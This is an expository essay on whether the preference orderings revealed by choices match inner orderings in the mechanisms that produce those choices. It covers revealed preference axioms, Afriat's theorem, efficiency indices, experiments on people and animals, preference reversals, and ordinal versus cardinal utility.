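# Whether the ordering revealed in choices is also an ordering in the mechanisms that produce them

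## Two kinds of fact about choice

A preference ordering ranks options from most to least preferred. Economists infer such rankings from what people buy, psychologists and biologists infer them from what animals eat or will work for, and neuroscientists look for them in the brain. All of them use words like "preference", "value" and "utility", sometimes for a ranking that fits a chooser's behavior and sometimes for a ranking inside the chooser that produces that behavior. The two can differ, and researchers disagree about when to treat them as the same.

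Suppose Ana gets a drink every morning from an office machine that sells coffee, tea and orange juice. The machine often runs out of something, so her menu (the set of options available on one occasion) changes from day to day. A colleague records her choices for two months. Ana takes coffee whenever the machine has it, tea when it has only tea and juice, and juice when there is nothing else. Every choice in the record fits the ranking of coffee over tea over juice, which is her revealed ordering. The colleague can use this ranking to predict tomorrow's drink from tomorrow's menu without knowing anything about what goes on in Ana's head. He has learned a pattern fact, a fact about which options she chooses from which menus, whatever produces the choices.

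Now suppose someone else could follow the mechanism and learn what Ana sees, remembers and wants, and which of these steps leads her to press a button. These are process facts. Perhaps some state in Ana registers how much she wants each drink, and she presses the button for the one she wants most. She then has an inner ordering, a ranking that her internal states carry and her decision process uses to select what she does. Or perhaps she presses the leftmost lit button, and the buttons happen to run coffee, tea, juice. The colleague's record would be the same in both cases, but in the second the order comes from the layout of the buttons.

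### Orderings and the numbers that represent them

"Ordering" has a precise meaning. Write A ≽ B for "the chooser finds A at least as preferable as B". In the definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives, this relation orders a set of options when it meets two conditions:

- Completeness: for any options A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A. If both hold, the chooser is indifferent between them.
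- Transitivity: for any options A, B and C, if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

Ana's record passes. She takes coffee over tea and tea over juice, so transitivity requires coffee over juice, and that is what she takes. (How regular a record must be before it reveals an ordering at all is a matter for further consistency axioms.)

Whether a preference is complete can depend on whether "prefers" describes choices or judgements. If it merely summarises choices, and Ana always takes something, completeness is automatic, but if it refers to a judgement in her mind, completeness can fail. She may take tea over juice on those days because the tea button is closer, without ever having formed a view about the two. The encyclopedia gives a more serious example, in which someone may have no settled comparison between two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty. That person's record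 of choices could still be complete even though their judgements are not.

A utility function assigns numbers to options, and it represents an ordering if u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A ≽ B. For a finite set of options, such a function exists if and only if the relation ≽ is complete and transitive. Assigning 3 to coffee, 2 to tea and 1 to juice represents Ana's ranking, and so does assigning them 100, 2 and −7. The scale is ordinal because only the order of the numbers has meaning.

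Arithmetic on ordinal numbers gives nonsense, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. One gamble gives an even chance of options numbered 2 and 4, and another gives an even chance of options numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. But an ordinal scale permits relabelling the 5 as 10, since the order stays the same. The averages are then 3 and 5, so the second gamble looks better.

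A cardinal scale also carries the relative size of the differences. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, obtained one by adding lotteries to the options. Offer Ana a choice between tea for certain and a ticket that yields coffee with probability p and juice otherwise, and vary p until she is indifferent. Say this happens at p = 3/4. Set juice at 0 and coffee at 1. If she values tickets by their expected utility, then

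u(tea) = 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4.

Someone else could set juice at 1 and coffee at 5, and would then have to put tea at 4. The two scales are related by u′ = 4u + 1, and any two cardinal scales for the same preferences satisfy u′ = au + b with a positive. The step from juice to tea is three times the step from tea to coffee on both scales. Strictly, this is an interval scale, like temperature in Celsius. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) contrasts it with a ratio scale, like length, on which "twice as much" also makes sense.

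The colleague obtained the 3/4 on his cardinal scale by watching more choices, so what he has is a richer pattern fact. Anyone who reads 3/4 as the strength of some state in Ana's head has added a claim about process. People can easily make this mistake because differences in utility sound like differences in how strongly Ana wants things, and because "utility" once had a psychological meaning. Before Vilfredo Pareto and others turned economics towards bare rankings, economists mostly took utility to be an amount of pleasure and derived preference from it.

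### Ultimate and proximal currencies

The philosopher David Spurrett distinguished pattern from process to clarify what researchers in several sciences mean by a "common currency". They often claim that choosers need one, a single quantity that all options have in some amount and by which they can be compared. In *Philosophers should be interested in 'common currency' claims*, Spurrett (2014) compares two such claims. The behavioural ecologists John McNamara and Alasdair Houston wanted a currency in which to compare the costs and benefits of behaviours for evolutionary fitness. Peter Shizgal and Kent Conover, who studied rats choosing between tastes and electrical stimulation of the brain, concluded that an animal must represent the utility of everything it chooses among on one dimension. The two claims are worded similarly, but only Shizgal and Conover's is about what happens inside the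 animal.

Spurrett calls a currency ultimate if it describes the pattern of behaviour, so any single ranking with which behaviour is consistent, even approximately, counts. He divides ultimate currencies into evolutionary ones, where value depends on contribution to fitness, and subjective ones, where it depends on the individual's revealed preferences or inferred utilities. Biologists usually reserve "ultimate" for fitness, so his usage is a little broader than theirs. An evolutionary currency has to pass a harder test, because the choices must be consistent in promoting fitness. The two kinds of currency often diverge. For example, people want sex with contraceptives, and laboratory animals will work for sweeteners with no food value.

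Spurrett defines a proximal currency as an organised set of states that carry information about the values of options, and requires that the processes that select actions use that information. A conventional chess program clearly has one, since it generates a tree of possible positions, scores them with an algorithm, and uses the scores to determine the move. The giant sea slug *Pleurobranchaea* provides a clear example of behaviour without one. It eats almost any animal matter it encounters, including other slugs' eggs, but does not eat its own eggs while laying. This is clearly good for its fitness, so the behaviour fits an evolutionary currency. A hormone released during laying produces the behaviour by inhibiting movement of the mouth, without any internal ranking of the slug's own eggs below other food.

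Several ultimate currencies can fit the same record of choices. Over the two months, Ana's choices follow both her revealed ordering and caffeine content, highest first, and both descriptions are true. But proximal claims compete with each other. If one person says that Ana's expected pleasure settled the choice and another says that a separate craving for caffeine did, they are giving rival accounts of the same event.

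Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, makes much the same distinction in newer terms. The utility function of standard economics is "preference-reflecting", meaning that it summarises preferences and is neutral about what generates them. The value that neuroscientists model is "preference-generating", meaning that it is a quantity in the mind whose level influences what the person picks. For Sripada, this quantity must also represent magnitudes to count as a common currency. Someone who encoded only which drink was better, not by how much, would have an inner ordering but no common currency.

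In a post from July 2014, *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2014), Spurrett divides the scientific questions about currencies into three groups, which in the terms used here come to this:

1. Is there order in the choices? That is, does the behaviour fit a single ranking?
2. Is there an ordering in the process? That is, do the processes that produce the behaviour consult a representation of values?
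3. How do the answers to these two questions bear on each other?

*Currencies can be 'ultimate' or 'proximal'* (2013), his earliest statement of the distinction, partly answers the last question. People who claim a proximal currency usually claim an ultimate one as well, because they expect order in the mechanism to produce order in behaviour. It is less safe to infer a proximal claim from an ultimate one. Many economists deliberately leave psychology out of their rankings, and some biologists describe adaptive behaviour in plants, which have no cognitive states that could produce a ranking.

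A chooser can compare options on one inner scale and still choose inconsistently if an option's place on the scale shifts with the menu. Sripada describes models in which this happens because attention wanders from one attribute to another while evidence for each option builds up. In these models, adding a job candidate who closely resembles candidate A reduces A's share of choices and leaves B's about the same, as happens in experiments.

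### Agreement, causation and identity

Someone who says that Ana's revealed ordering "is" an ordering in her mind or brain could mean any of three things.

The weakest is agreement, where some ranking inside Ana puts the drinks in the same order as her choices do. Suppose she likes coffee best, then tea, then juice, but arrives half asleep and presses the leftmost lit button, with the buttons still in the order coffee, tea, juice. The two rankings match on every pair, but her liking has no effect on what she drinks. (Strictly, her liking is then not an inner ordering, since an inner ordering has to play a part in the selection.) Two more months of records would not reveal this, but moving the buttons would. If juice were on the left, someone who presses the leftmost button would start coming back with juice, while someone who chooses by liking would look for the coffee. Changing the liking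 would also work. If a bad batch puts Ana off coffee and she keeps taking it, her liking was never affecting her choices.

A person's choices and ranking can also agree because the choices produced the ranking. If Ana is asked which drink she likes best, she may think over what she usually chooses and answer "coffee, I suppose".

Causation is the stronger claim that the inner ranking produces the choices, and that this is why the two agree. If so, changing the ranking should change the choices, while changing the layout of the machine should mostly leave them as they were. The claim also raises the question of when the ranking has its effect. Suppose that in Ana's first weeks each good cup strengthened her tendency to press the button that produced it and each poor one weakened it, until she pressed without comparing anything. How good she found the drinks in those weeks explains why her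 habit now favours coffee, but she makes no comparison of values this morning. Sripada argues that this sort of learning still uses a common currency, though only during the learning phase and not at the moment of decision. Hayden and Niv, the critics he is answering, regard such learning as a route to choice without value. The critics seem to give the better description of what settles today's choice, unless the graded tendencies themselves meet the conditions for an inner ordering.

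The strongest claim is identity, which holds that the pattern in someone's choices and the process behind them are one fact under two descriptions, in the way that the temperature of a gas is the average energy of its moving molecules. The two versions of Ana count against this as a general thesis. One compares drinks and the other presses the leftmost button, but their choices share a pattern, so having the pattern cannot be the same thing as having one particular process. A defender can still claim identity in the single case and say that *this* Ana's disposition to take coffee over tea just is a certain state of her mechanism, as one might say that a glass's fragility just is its molecular structure. That is more plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the inner ranking explains the disposition, because nothing explains itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of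 Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists take preference to be a judgement that explains dispositions to choose "as opposed to being identical with" them, which amounts to accepting causation and rejecting identity.

Economists also make an identity claim, which is easy to confuse with this one. Revealed preference theory, in the words of Camerer et al. (2004), "simply equates unobserved preferences with observed choices". This makes the word "preference" refer to the pattern of choices and leaves open what the process behind them is like. So an economist who says that preferences are choices has not yet identified the pattern with anything inside the chooser.

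### Why the disciplines disagree

The disciplines disagree partly because they want a ranking for different purposes. An economist can often predict how sales will respond to a price from the pattern of choices alone, as Ana's colleague can. Spurrett adds that many economists believe their subject made progress by leaving psychology behind, so they see an offer of new psychological foundations as a step back. Behaviourist psychologists also distrusted talk of inner states, but they were always trying to do psychology, and better instruments for measuring the brain gave them new evidence that met their own standards. Neuroscientists study the mechanism directly and need some hypothesis about what it computes. Camerer et al., who were arguing for bringing neuroscience into economics, thought that models in which people behave "as if" they maximise utility made good sense as long as the brain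 remained largely a black box.

The other part is philosophical. In "The case for mindless economics" (2008), the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued that choices are the only proper evidence for an economic theory, and that a theory's content is only what it implies about choices. Dietrich and List reply in "Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics" (2016) that the claim about content does not follow from the claim about evidence. Archaeologists use pots and ruins as evidence for theories about how people lived. Similarly, someone whose only evidence is Ana's choices can still make a true or false claim about what produced them.

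Dietrich and List, however, deny that an account of brain processes could replace an explanation that cites states of mind. Their example is Franz, who walks to Starbucks for a cappuccino because he wants coffee and believes that Starbucks has some and his office has none. So even people who agree that an inner ordering must be a fact about process can disagree about whether to look for it in Franz's wants and beliefs or in the activity of his neurons.

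## When choices reveal an ordering

Choices must fit an ordering before anyone can match that ordering with something inside the chooser, and some records of choices fit none. Economists have worked out the conditions a record must meet to fit an ordering, and researchers have since tested the choices of people, monkeys, rats and worms against them.

### The weak axiom

The American economist Paul Samuelson began this work in 1938. According to *Is The Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference Falsifiable?*, an article from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, he was responding to attacks on utility as something purely subjective that nobody could observe. He wanted a theory of demand that rested on choices instead. Its central condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, comes to this for menus: if someone takes x from a menu that also contains y, they never take y from a menu that also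 contains x. (This simple version assumes that they take one option each time and are never indifferent.)

Suppose Ana takes coffee when the office machine has coffee, tea and juice, but takes tea when the juice has run out. She has broken the weak axiom, because the lack of juice is no reason to rank tea above coffee.

The axiom only detects conflicts between two menus that share a pair of options, so a record can pass it and still fit no ranking. Suppose Ana takes coffee over tea, tea over juice, and juice over coffee, and the machine never has all three at once. No two of these choices conflict directly. A menu with all three drinks would expose the problem, because whichever one she took, she chose one of the others over it on another day. For records without such menus, a test has to rule out cycles of any length.

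### Budgets and Afriat's theorem

A shopper's menu is every basket of goods they can afford. If Ana buys one basket when another would have cost no more, she reveals that she finds the first at least as good. If the other would have cost less, she reveals a strict preference, since she could have bought it and had money left over for more. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, write this with p^t for the prices on occasion t and x^t for the basket bought:

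- x^t R x^s (revealed preferred) if p^t·x^t ≥ p^t·x^s
- x^t P x^s (strictly revealed preferred) if p^t·x^t > p^t·x^s

The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, forbids any chain x¹ R x² R … R x^K that closes with x^K P x¹. Someone who maximizes utility and always wants more must obey it, because such a chain would require the utility of x¹ to be greater than itself.

Sydney Afriat proved the converse in 1967. Any finite record of purchases that satisfies GARP fits some utility function that is continuous, concave and strictly increasing, meaning that more of any good is always better. The last condition matters because a function that gives every basket the same number fits every possible record. Concavity adds no testable restriction, because any finite record that fits a preference for which a better basket always exists nearby also fits a concave utility function.

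The proof constructs the function out of prices and quantities. Say apples cost 1 euro and oranges 2, and Ana spends 10 euros on 6 apples and 2 oranges. Later apples cost 2 and oranges 1, and she spends 10 euros on 2 apples and 6 oranges. Each time the other basket would have cost 14, so GARP holds. With a for apples and o for oranges, Afriat's method allows this utility function:

U(a, o) = the smaller of (a + 2o − 10) and (2a + o − 10).

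At the first prices, any basket within Ana's budget makes the first expression zero or less. The basket she bought scores zero, so no basket she could afford scores higher. The same reasoning applies to the second purchase. This function was built from the prices, and it fits all of Ana's choices without assuming that she computes it.

U is ordinal, so any increasing transformation of it, such as its cube, fits equally well. With so few purchases, even the ranking is undetermined. The function above ties Ana's two baskets. Adding 3 to its second expression ranks the basket with more oranges higher, while subtracting 3 ranks the other higher, and both versions still fit her two purchases. More purchases at prices that make the budgets overlap would narrow the possible rankings. Until then, her choices reveal a family of orderings, and finding a ranking in her head that agrees with one of them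 is a weaker result than it might seem.

### A violation and its size

Now suppose that Ana had bought these baskets instead, again written as (apples, oranges):

| Prices | Basket bought | Cost | Other basket | What it would have cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (2, 4) | 10 | (4, 2) | 8 |
| (2, 1) | (4, 2) | 10 | (2, 4) | 8 |

On the first trip she strictly reveals that she prefers (2, 4) to (4, 2), and on the second she strictly reveals the opposite, so no strictly increasing utility function fits both choices.

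A plain pass or fail would treat this like a slip of a few cents, so researchers usually report how bad the violations are. Most use Afriat's critical cost efficiency index. Choose a fraction e between 0 and 1, and let each purchase reveal a preference only over baskets that cost no more than e times what the shopper spent. The index is the largest e at which the record satisfies GARP. (Strictly it is the least upper bound of such values.)

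Ana spent 10 each time, and the basket she rejected cost 8, so we compare 10e with 8. If e is above 0.8, 10e is more than 8, and each basket is still strictly preferred to the other. At e = 0.8 the two amounts are equal, so each basket is only weakly preferred to the other, which is consistent if she is indifferent between them. Her index is therefore 0.8.

Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, interpret the index as a measure of wasted money. Whatever well-behaved utility function we attribute to Ana, she could have done just as well for about 20% less on at least one trip. Under some such function, she never wasted much more than that.

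### How orderly real choices are

People choose fairly consistently, though far from perfectly. *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) reports a large test in the Netherlands with 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households. Each participant saw 25 budget lines and clicked a position on each to divide an investment between two accounts. The slope of the line set how many points in one account they had to give up for a point in the other. Each account had an even chance of paying out, and participants received real money for one randomly selected round. The 2013 working-paper version gives a mean index of 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average to remove the violations.

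That number is hard to interpret without a baseline, since someone who clicks at random will often avoid serious violations by luck. In *Experimental evidence of physician social preferences*, which used similar budgets to study giving, 25,000 simulated random choosers averaged 0.60. The budgets differed, so the comparison is rough, but the Dutch participants look much closer to consistent than to random. Students and staff at Berkeley averaged even higher in an earlier laboratory experiment, at 0.954 over 50 budgets.

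The index also seems to measure something that lasts beyond the experiment. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15–19% more household wealth. This association barely changed when Choi and colleagues added further controls, though it is still only a correlation.

But a high score can come from poor choices. Someone who puts every point in the first account scores a perfect 1, even though this often means buying the more expensive account when both are equally likely to pay. To detect this, the researchers added a mirror image of each person's record, with the accounts swapped. The swap should make no difference to someone who cares only about the money and the chances of getting it. The mean score fell to 0.733, though some drop was to be expected because adding data can never raise the index. Choi and colleagues also point out that a person may pass GARP by using a simple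 rule to cope with a complicated problem, in which case the revealed ordering may not be their true one.

Monkeys do well on similar tests if preference is defined more loosely. In *Monkeys choose as if maximizing utility* (Pastor-Bernier, Plott and Schultz, 2017), two rhesus monkeys chose between bundles, each with set amounts of two drinks. The experimenters kept one bundle fixed and varied the other until the monkey chose each about half the time, and they found 921 such indifference points. One monkey, for example, would give up about 0.2 ml of blackcurrant juice to get 0.1 ml of grape juice. In the most demanding of three sets of transitivity tests, average violation rates ranged from 0.4% to 8.5% of trials, and a version of Afriat's index was between 0.83 and 1.

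The monkeys did not always make the same choice from the same pair, so Pastor-Bernier and colleagues counted a bundle as preferred if the monkey took it more often. The ordering they found is in these frequencies, and any single choice could go against it. The ordering also shifted with the animal's state. After a monkey had drunk a lot of grape juice, it would give up less blackcurrant juice for more grape. They also tested the weak axiom over 1,438 choices, and the monkeys' favourite of two bundles stayed the favourite when a third was added. But the favourite was well above both of the others in value, so the test could have detected only a large effect of adding the third bundle.

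The economists John Kagel and Raymond Battalio pioneered experiments in the 1970s that gave rats budgets to spend. In a later study, *Budget Constraints Affect Male Rats' Choices between Differently Priced Commodities*, rats had a limited number of nosepokes to spend on chocolate or vanilla soymilk. They preferred chocolate at equal prices and shifted their spending when the prices changed. A price rise also makes the buyer poorer, so in some sessions the experimenters adjusted the budget to compensate. If a rat can still afford its old bundle after the price of chocolate rises, then under the weak axiom it should not buy more chocolate than before. Any bundle with more chocolate would have cost less than the old one at the old prices, and the rat didn't choose it then. The rats substituted in the direction the axiom requires, which is good evidence of order but a weaker test than checking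 GARP across many crossing budgets.

The simplest animal to pass a test of GARP so far is a worm with 302 neurons. In *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023) held each worm where two streams of bacteria met, so that it could feed from either by moving its head. The worm eats by pumping its throat, so when one food was diluted, it needed more pumps to eat the same amount. Seven combinations of food densities served as budgets, and the worms' average consumption across them never violated GARP.

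This is weak evidence of an ordering, because by the researchers' own calculation, worms that fed at random would pass the seven-budget test 87% of the time. They therefore fitted a curve to the data and used it to simulate choices on a harder set of 11 budgets, which random feeders would pass only 6% of the time. The simulated choices passed at least 98% of the time. But each real worm faced only one budget, so no worm could contradict itself. The experiment shows an ordering in the worms' average choices, but doesn't show that any individual worm has one.

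### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

All of these studies asked for preferences in one way. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who are psychologists, found that a second way of asking can produce a different ordering from the same person. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, describes an experiment that they ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Chips were worth 25 cents, and one pair of bets was:

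- The P bet wins 12 chips with probability 11/12 and loses 24 with probability 1/12.
- The $ bet wins 79 chips with probability 2/12 and loses 5 with probability 10/12.

Gamblers chose between a P bet and a $ bet, each worth 9 chips on average, and later gave the lowest price at which they would sell each. They chose the two bets about equally often, but of those who chose the P bet, 87% put a higher price on the $ bet.

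Carelessness would not explain this, because it should also produce reversals in the other direction, which are rare. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiments, from 1971, people who stated selling prices for imaginary bets chose P and priced $ higher in 42.5% of cases, and did the opposite in 3.1%, according to Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding as applied to economics. When they paid people according to their decisions, 70% of P choices conflicted with the prices, compared with 56% without the incentive. Later experimenters eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

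Revealed preference theory concerns what people do, not what they say. In the experiments with real stakes, naming a price was a choice with consequences, because it helped determine whether the participant sold the bet or played it. A random device made an offer for the bet, and the participant sold if the offer was at least the price they had named and otherwise played the bet.

Suppose someone chooses bet P over bet $, but prices $ at 10 and P at 6. If the prices are right, they are indifferent between P and 6, and between $ and 10. They then prefer 6 to $, value $ the same as 10, and prefer 10 to 6, which is a cycle. So either their preferences are intransitive or a stated price isn't the amount of cash they would treat as equal to the bet when choosing. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman separated the two explanations in 1990 by also having people choose between bets and cash. Only 10% of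 the reversals were intransitive. The other 90% came from a mismatch between pricing and choosing, mostly because people priced the $ bet too high.

A likely cause of these reversals is that a question about money draws attention to the money in the bet. People start from the large prize and adjust downwards, but not far enough. When Slovic and his colleagues replaced some cash prizes with things like a week's cinema pass, reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

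Slovic concludes that people often construct a preference when asked for one, and that the method of asking helps determine what they construct. The 90% figure fits this view, but it also fits the rival view that people have a stable ordering, which choice reveals and pricing distorts. Slovic warns that calling a price "too high" doesn't settle which response is the true one, since the label only means that the price is inconsistent with the choice. Any reason to think the choices show the real ordering has to come from outside the choices and prices themselves. The reversals do establish that a person can have one revealed ordering for each procedure and none that covers both.

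### Decoys and cycles

Choices alone can also fail to reveal an ordering. Imagine a shop that sells a light laptop with a short battery life and a heavy one with a long battery life. It then adds a third that is heavier than the second and has a slightly shorter battery life. Hardly anyone buys the third, but it makes the second look better, so some people who would have bought the first now buy the second. This is a decoy effect, which Parrish, Afrifa and Beran (2018) define in *Exploring decoy effects on computerized task preferences in rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta)* as an inferior third option changing the relative preference for the original two.

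A person who chooses a light laptop over a heavy one, but chooses the heavy one when a third laptop is added, breaks the weak axiom. Most studies, however, only have shares of choices across many people or trials. If the heavy laptop's share rises when the third is added, not everyone is choosing by a fixed ranking, because anyone who ranks it first of three also ranks it first of two. A change in the ratio between the two original shares does not show this, because the third laptop can take most of its buyers from the one it resembles.

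Tversky reported another kind of failure in 1969, in choices between gambles. The gambles ranged from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00, each offering a slightly better chance of a slightly smaller prize than the one before. Some participants usually took the bigger prize when choosing between neighbouring gambles, because the chances looked almost the same. They usually took the better chance when choosing between the first and last gambles, so their majority choices formed a cycle.

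Whether these participants really had intransitive preferences is still in dispute. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed the data in 1985 and found that only one of Tversky's eight participants departed from transitivity by more than chance could explain. In 2011 Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober went further and argued that majorities are the wrong thing to look at. Suppose that Ana wakes up with one of three rankings, each equally often:

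1. coffee, tea, juice
2. tea, juice, coffee
3. juice, coffee, tea

Suppose a woman's ranking of drinks varies among three equally likely orders: coffee, tea, juice; tea, juice, coffee; and juice, coffee, tea. She will choose coffee over tea, tea over juice, and juice over coffee, each two thirds of the time. Her majority choices form a cycle, although each of her rankings is transitive. Regenwetter and his colleagues tested whether some mixture of transitive rankings could produce the observed frequencies, rather than checking majority choices for cycles, and found that it nearly always could. Michael Birnbaum replied that their test assumes repeated choices are independent, and that pooling the trials can hide intransitive patterns.

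Even if the defenders of transitivity are right and Ana has a ranking each morning, her choices over two months still don't reveal one overall ranking.

### What counts as the same option

Every test so far depends on how someone decides to sort choices into options. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued that nobody can call choices inconsistent without knowing something about what the chooser is trying to do. Suppose there is one apple left in the office fruit bowl and Ana takes nothing. The next day there are two, and she takes one. This breaks the weak axiom, because she chose nothing over an apple on the first day and an apple over nothing on the second. But Ana likes apples and is just too polite to take the last one. If "taking the last apple" and "taking an apple and leaving one" are different options, her choices don't conflict.

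This is a sensible thing to say about Ana, but redescribing the options can make anyone's choices consistent. In Hausman's example in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, Jack prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. The cycle disappears if x counts as one option when the alternative is y and a different option when the alternative is z. If every option includes a description of the menu it came from, no option appears on two menus, so no two choices can conflict. Every chooser then has a revealed ordering, so we learn nothing about a chooser from the fact that they have one.

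Hausman discusses a remedy from the philosopher John Broome, who would treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Ana's apples count as different outcomes, because manners give her a reason to care whether an apple is the last one. Jack would have to explain why x is better or worse depending on what he turned down. This blocks the trick, but anyone testing for consistency must first have a theory of what it's rational to care about.

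A more empirical approach would be to find out what Ana responds to. If she takes the last apple when nobody else is in the office, the description should probably mention other people. Her beliefs matter too. As Hausman notes, someone can prefer x and still take y because they wrongly think x isn't available, so the economist needs to know which options they believe they have. An economist who makes both corrections will get a more useful ordering, but it will depend on claims about what Ana notices, believes or cares about as well as on her choices.

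## The different utilities economists fit to choices

Economists have used "utility" for several different quantities, so anyone asking whether something in a chooser's head matches the chooser's utility first has to say which quantity they mean. These quantities differ in what their numbers mean and in how they treat risk, error and delay, and they sometimes rank different options first.

### From felt pleasure to bare rankings

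The oldest kind of utility was a feeling. Jeremy Bentham told his readers to judge an action by adding up the pleasures it brings and subtracting the pains. William Stanley Jevons built an economic theory on this idea in *The Theory of Political Economy* (1871), arguing that amounts of pleasure and pain continually prompt us to buy, sell, work and rest. In an 1866 paper, he had plotted the intensity of a feeling against time and taken the area under the curve as its quantity. By this measure, ten minutes of pleasure at intensity 4 equals twenty minutes at intensity 2.

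This is a claim about process, since the feelings are supposed to cause the choices. But Jevons doubted that anyone would ever measure feelings directly. He proposed to estimate them from their effects on choices, as recorded in market prices, much as physicists measure gravity by the swing of a pendulum.

A remark by Alexander Bain, which Jevons quotes with approval, shows a problem with this. Bain thought it trivially true that the greater of two pleasures decides the action, because the action alone determines which pleasure is greater. If that is right, no choice could ever show that Ana took the less pleasant drink, and saying that pleasure moves her adds nothing to saying what she chose. Jevons would have needed some evidence of feeling apart from choice, just as physicists have evidence of gravity apart from pendulums.

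Jevons's theory only needed the point where a shopper has bought enough of a good that a little more would please them as much as the money it costs. According to Moscati's *Measuring Utility*, Jevons and his contemporaries took measurement to mean finding a unit and counting how many times it goes into the thing measured, so they were not "cardinalists" in today's sense.

Early in the twentieth century, Pareto and his followers found that the theory of demand did not need utility to measure feelings. Suppose Ana buys the best basket of apples and oranges she can afford. At that basket, the extra utility of a little more apple, divided by the extra utility of a little more orange, equals the ratio of their prices. Cubing all her (positive) utility numbers multiplies both extra utilities by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change and she buys the same basket. Any relabelling that keeps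 the baskets in the same order gives the same demand, so demand depends only on that order.

Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, divide the resulting doctrine, ordinalism, into three claims:

1. Utility functions only represent preferences.
2. Preferences only rank options.
3. Choices only inform an observer about that ranking.

Someone can accept the first claim and reject the second. A person may prefer hot chocolate to coffee more strongly than they prefer tea to herbal tea, in which case their preferences contain more than a ranking. Pareto noticed that a shopper might compare one improvement with another, but he thought such comparisons too imprecise for science. So economists can learn all they need about demand from an ordinal utility function, even if it leaves out how strongly the shopper prefers one option to another.

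### What lotteries add

Von Neumann and Morgenstern got a richer scale out of choices among lotteries. For Ana, with juice at 0 and coffee at 1, tea came out at 3/4. The method works only if her preferences meet certain conditions. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists three besides completeness and transitivity:

- Continuity: if she ranks coffee over tea over juice, some ticket for coffee or juice falls between coffee and tea, and another falls between tea and juice.
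- Independence: if she finds tea at least as good as juice, she finds a ticket for tea at least as good as a ticket for juice, provided both have the same chance of winning and the same consolation prize.
- Reduction: she cares about the overall chances, and not about how many draws it takes to settle them.

If and only if her preferences meet all five conditions, there is a utility function for which the order of the tickets by expected utility matches her order of preference. That function is unique except for its zero and its unit.

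This uniqueness holds only if Ana's preferences are written as expected utilities. Suppose an economist works out the expected utility of every ticket and then squares it. The squares rank the tickets in the same order, so they represent her preferences just as well. But tea now has 9/16, and the step from juice to tea is 9/7 of the step from tea to coffee, instead of three times it. Because the 3-to-1 ratio depends on using expected utilities, Baccelli and Mongin call the expected-utility scale "relatively" cardinal.

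It is also unclear what the 3/4 measures. Ana may insist on a 3/4 chance of coffee because she likes tea nearly as much, or because she dislikes gambling with her morning drink. In *‘Cardinal Utility’ and Risky Choice*, Bouyssou and Vansnick treat lottery utility and the strength of preference differences as separate functions, and work out the conditions under which the two coincide, which Ana may not meet.

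The philosopher Patrick Suppes hoped to infer differences in preference from choices that didn't involve gambling. In an example from 1955, a housewife who owns a toaster and a waxer can trade the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. The trade she picks shows which improvement she values more. Ten years later, Suppes and his colleague Duncan Luce knew of no experiment that had tried this. Suppes did run experiments with gambles, but even there he had trouble finding an event with even odds whose outcomes people didn't care about for their own sake. His participants seemed to have preferences between heads and tails, so he and his co-workers settled on a die with the nonsense syllables ZEJ and ZOJ on its faces.

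Here is what Ana's numbers would support on each kind of scale:

| Scale | Free choices | Supports | Does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any numbers in the right order | She prefers tea to juice. | Tea is closer to coffee than to juice. |
| Lottery utility | Zero and unit | She would swap tea for a ticket with an 80% chance of coffee and otherwise juice. | Going from juice to tea pleases her three times as much as going from tea to coffee. |
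| Felt pleasure, if anyone could measure it | Unit | Coffee gives her twice the pleasure of tea. | Coffee gives her more pleasure than it gives her colleague. |

Jevons accepted the last restriction. He thought one mind might be a thousand times more sensitive than another without anyone being able to tell.

Lottery utility also depends on many choices that nobody ever faces, and *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that offering someone a choice can change what they believe. If a colleague offers Ana a coffee ticket, she may suspect that the machine is out of coffee. Her choice can then differ from her current ranking of the options. The textbook concludes that the lottery method at best recovers utilities from her current ranking, which is closer to a judgement than to a pattern of choice.

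### Two theories of risk

Many people violate independence. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, the psychologists who published prospect theory in 1979, asked people to choose between 3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000. Most took the certain 3,000. But when the choice was between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, most took the chance of 4,000.

No utility function fits someone who makes both of these choices. Set the utility of getting nothing at 0. The first choice requires

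u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000),

and the second requires

0.2 × u(4,000) > 0.25 × u(3,000).

Multiplying the second line by 4 gives 0.8 × u(4,000) > u(3,000), which contradicts the first.

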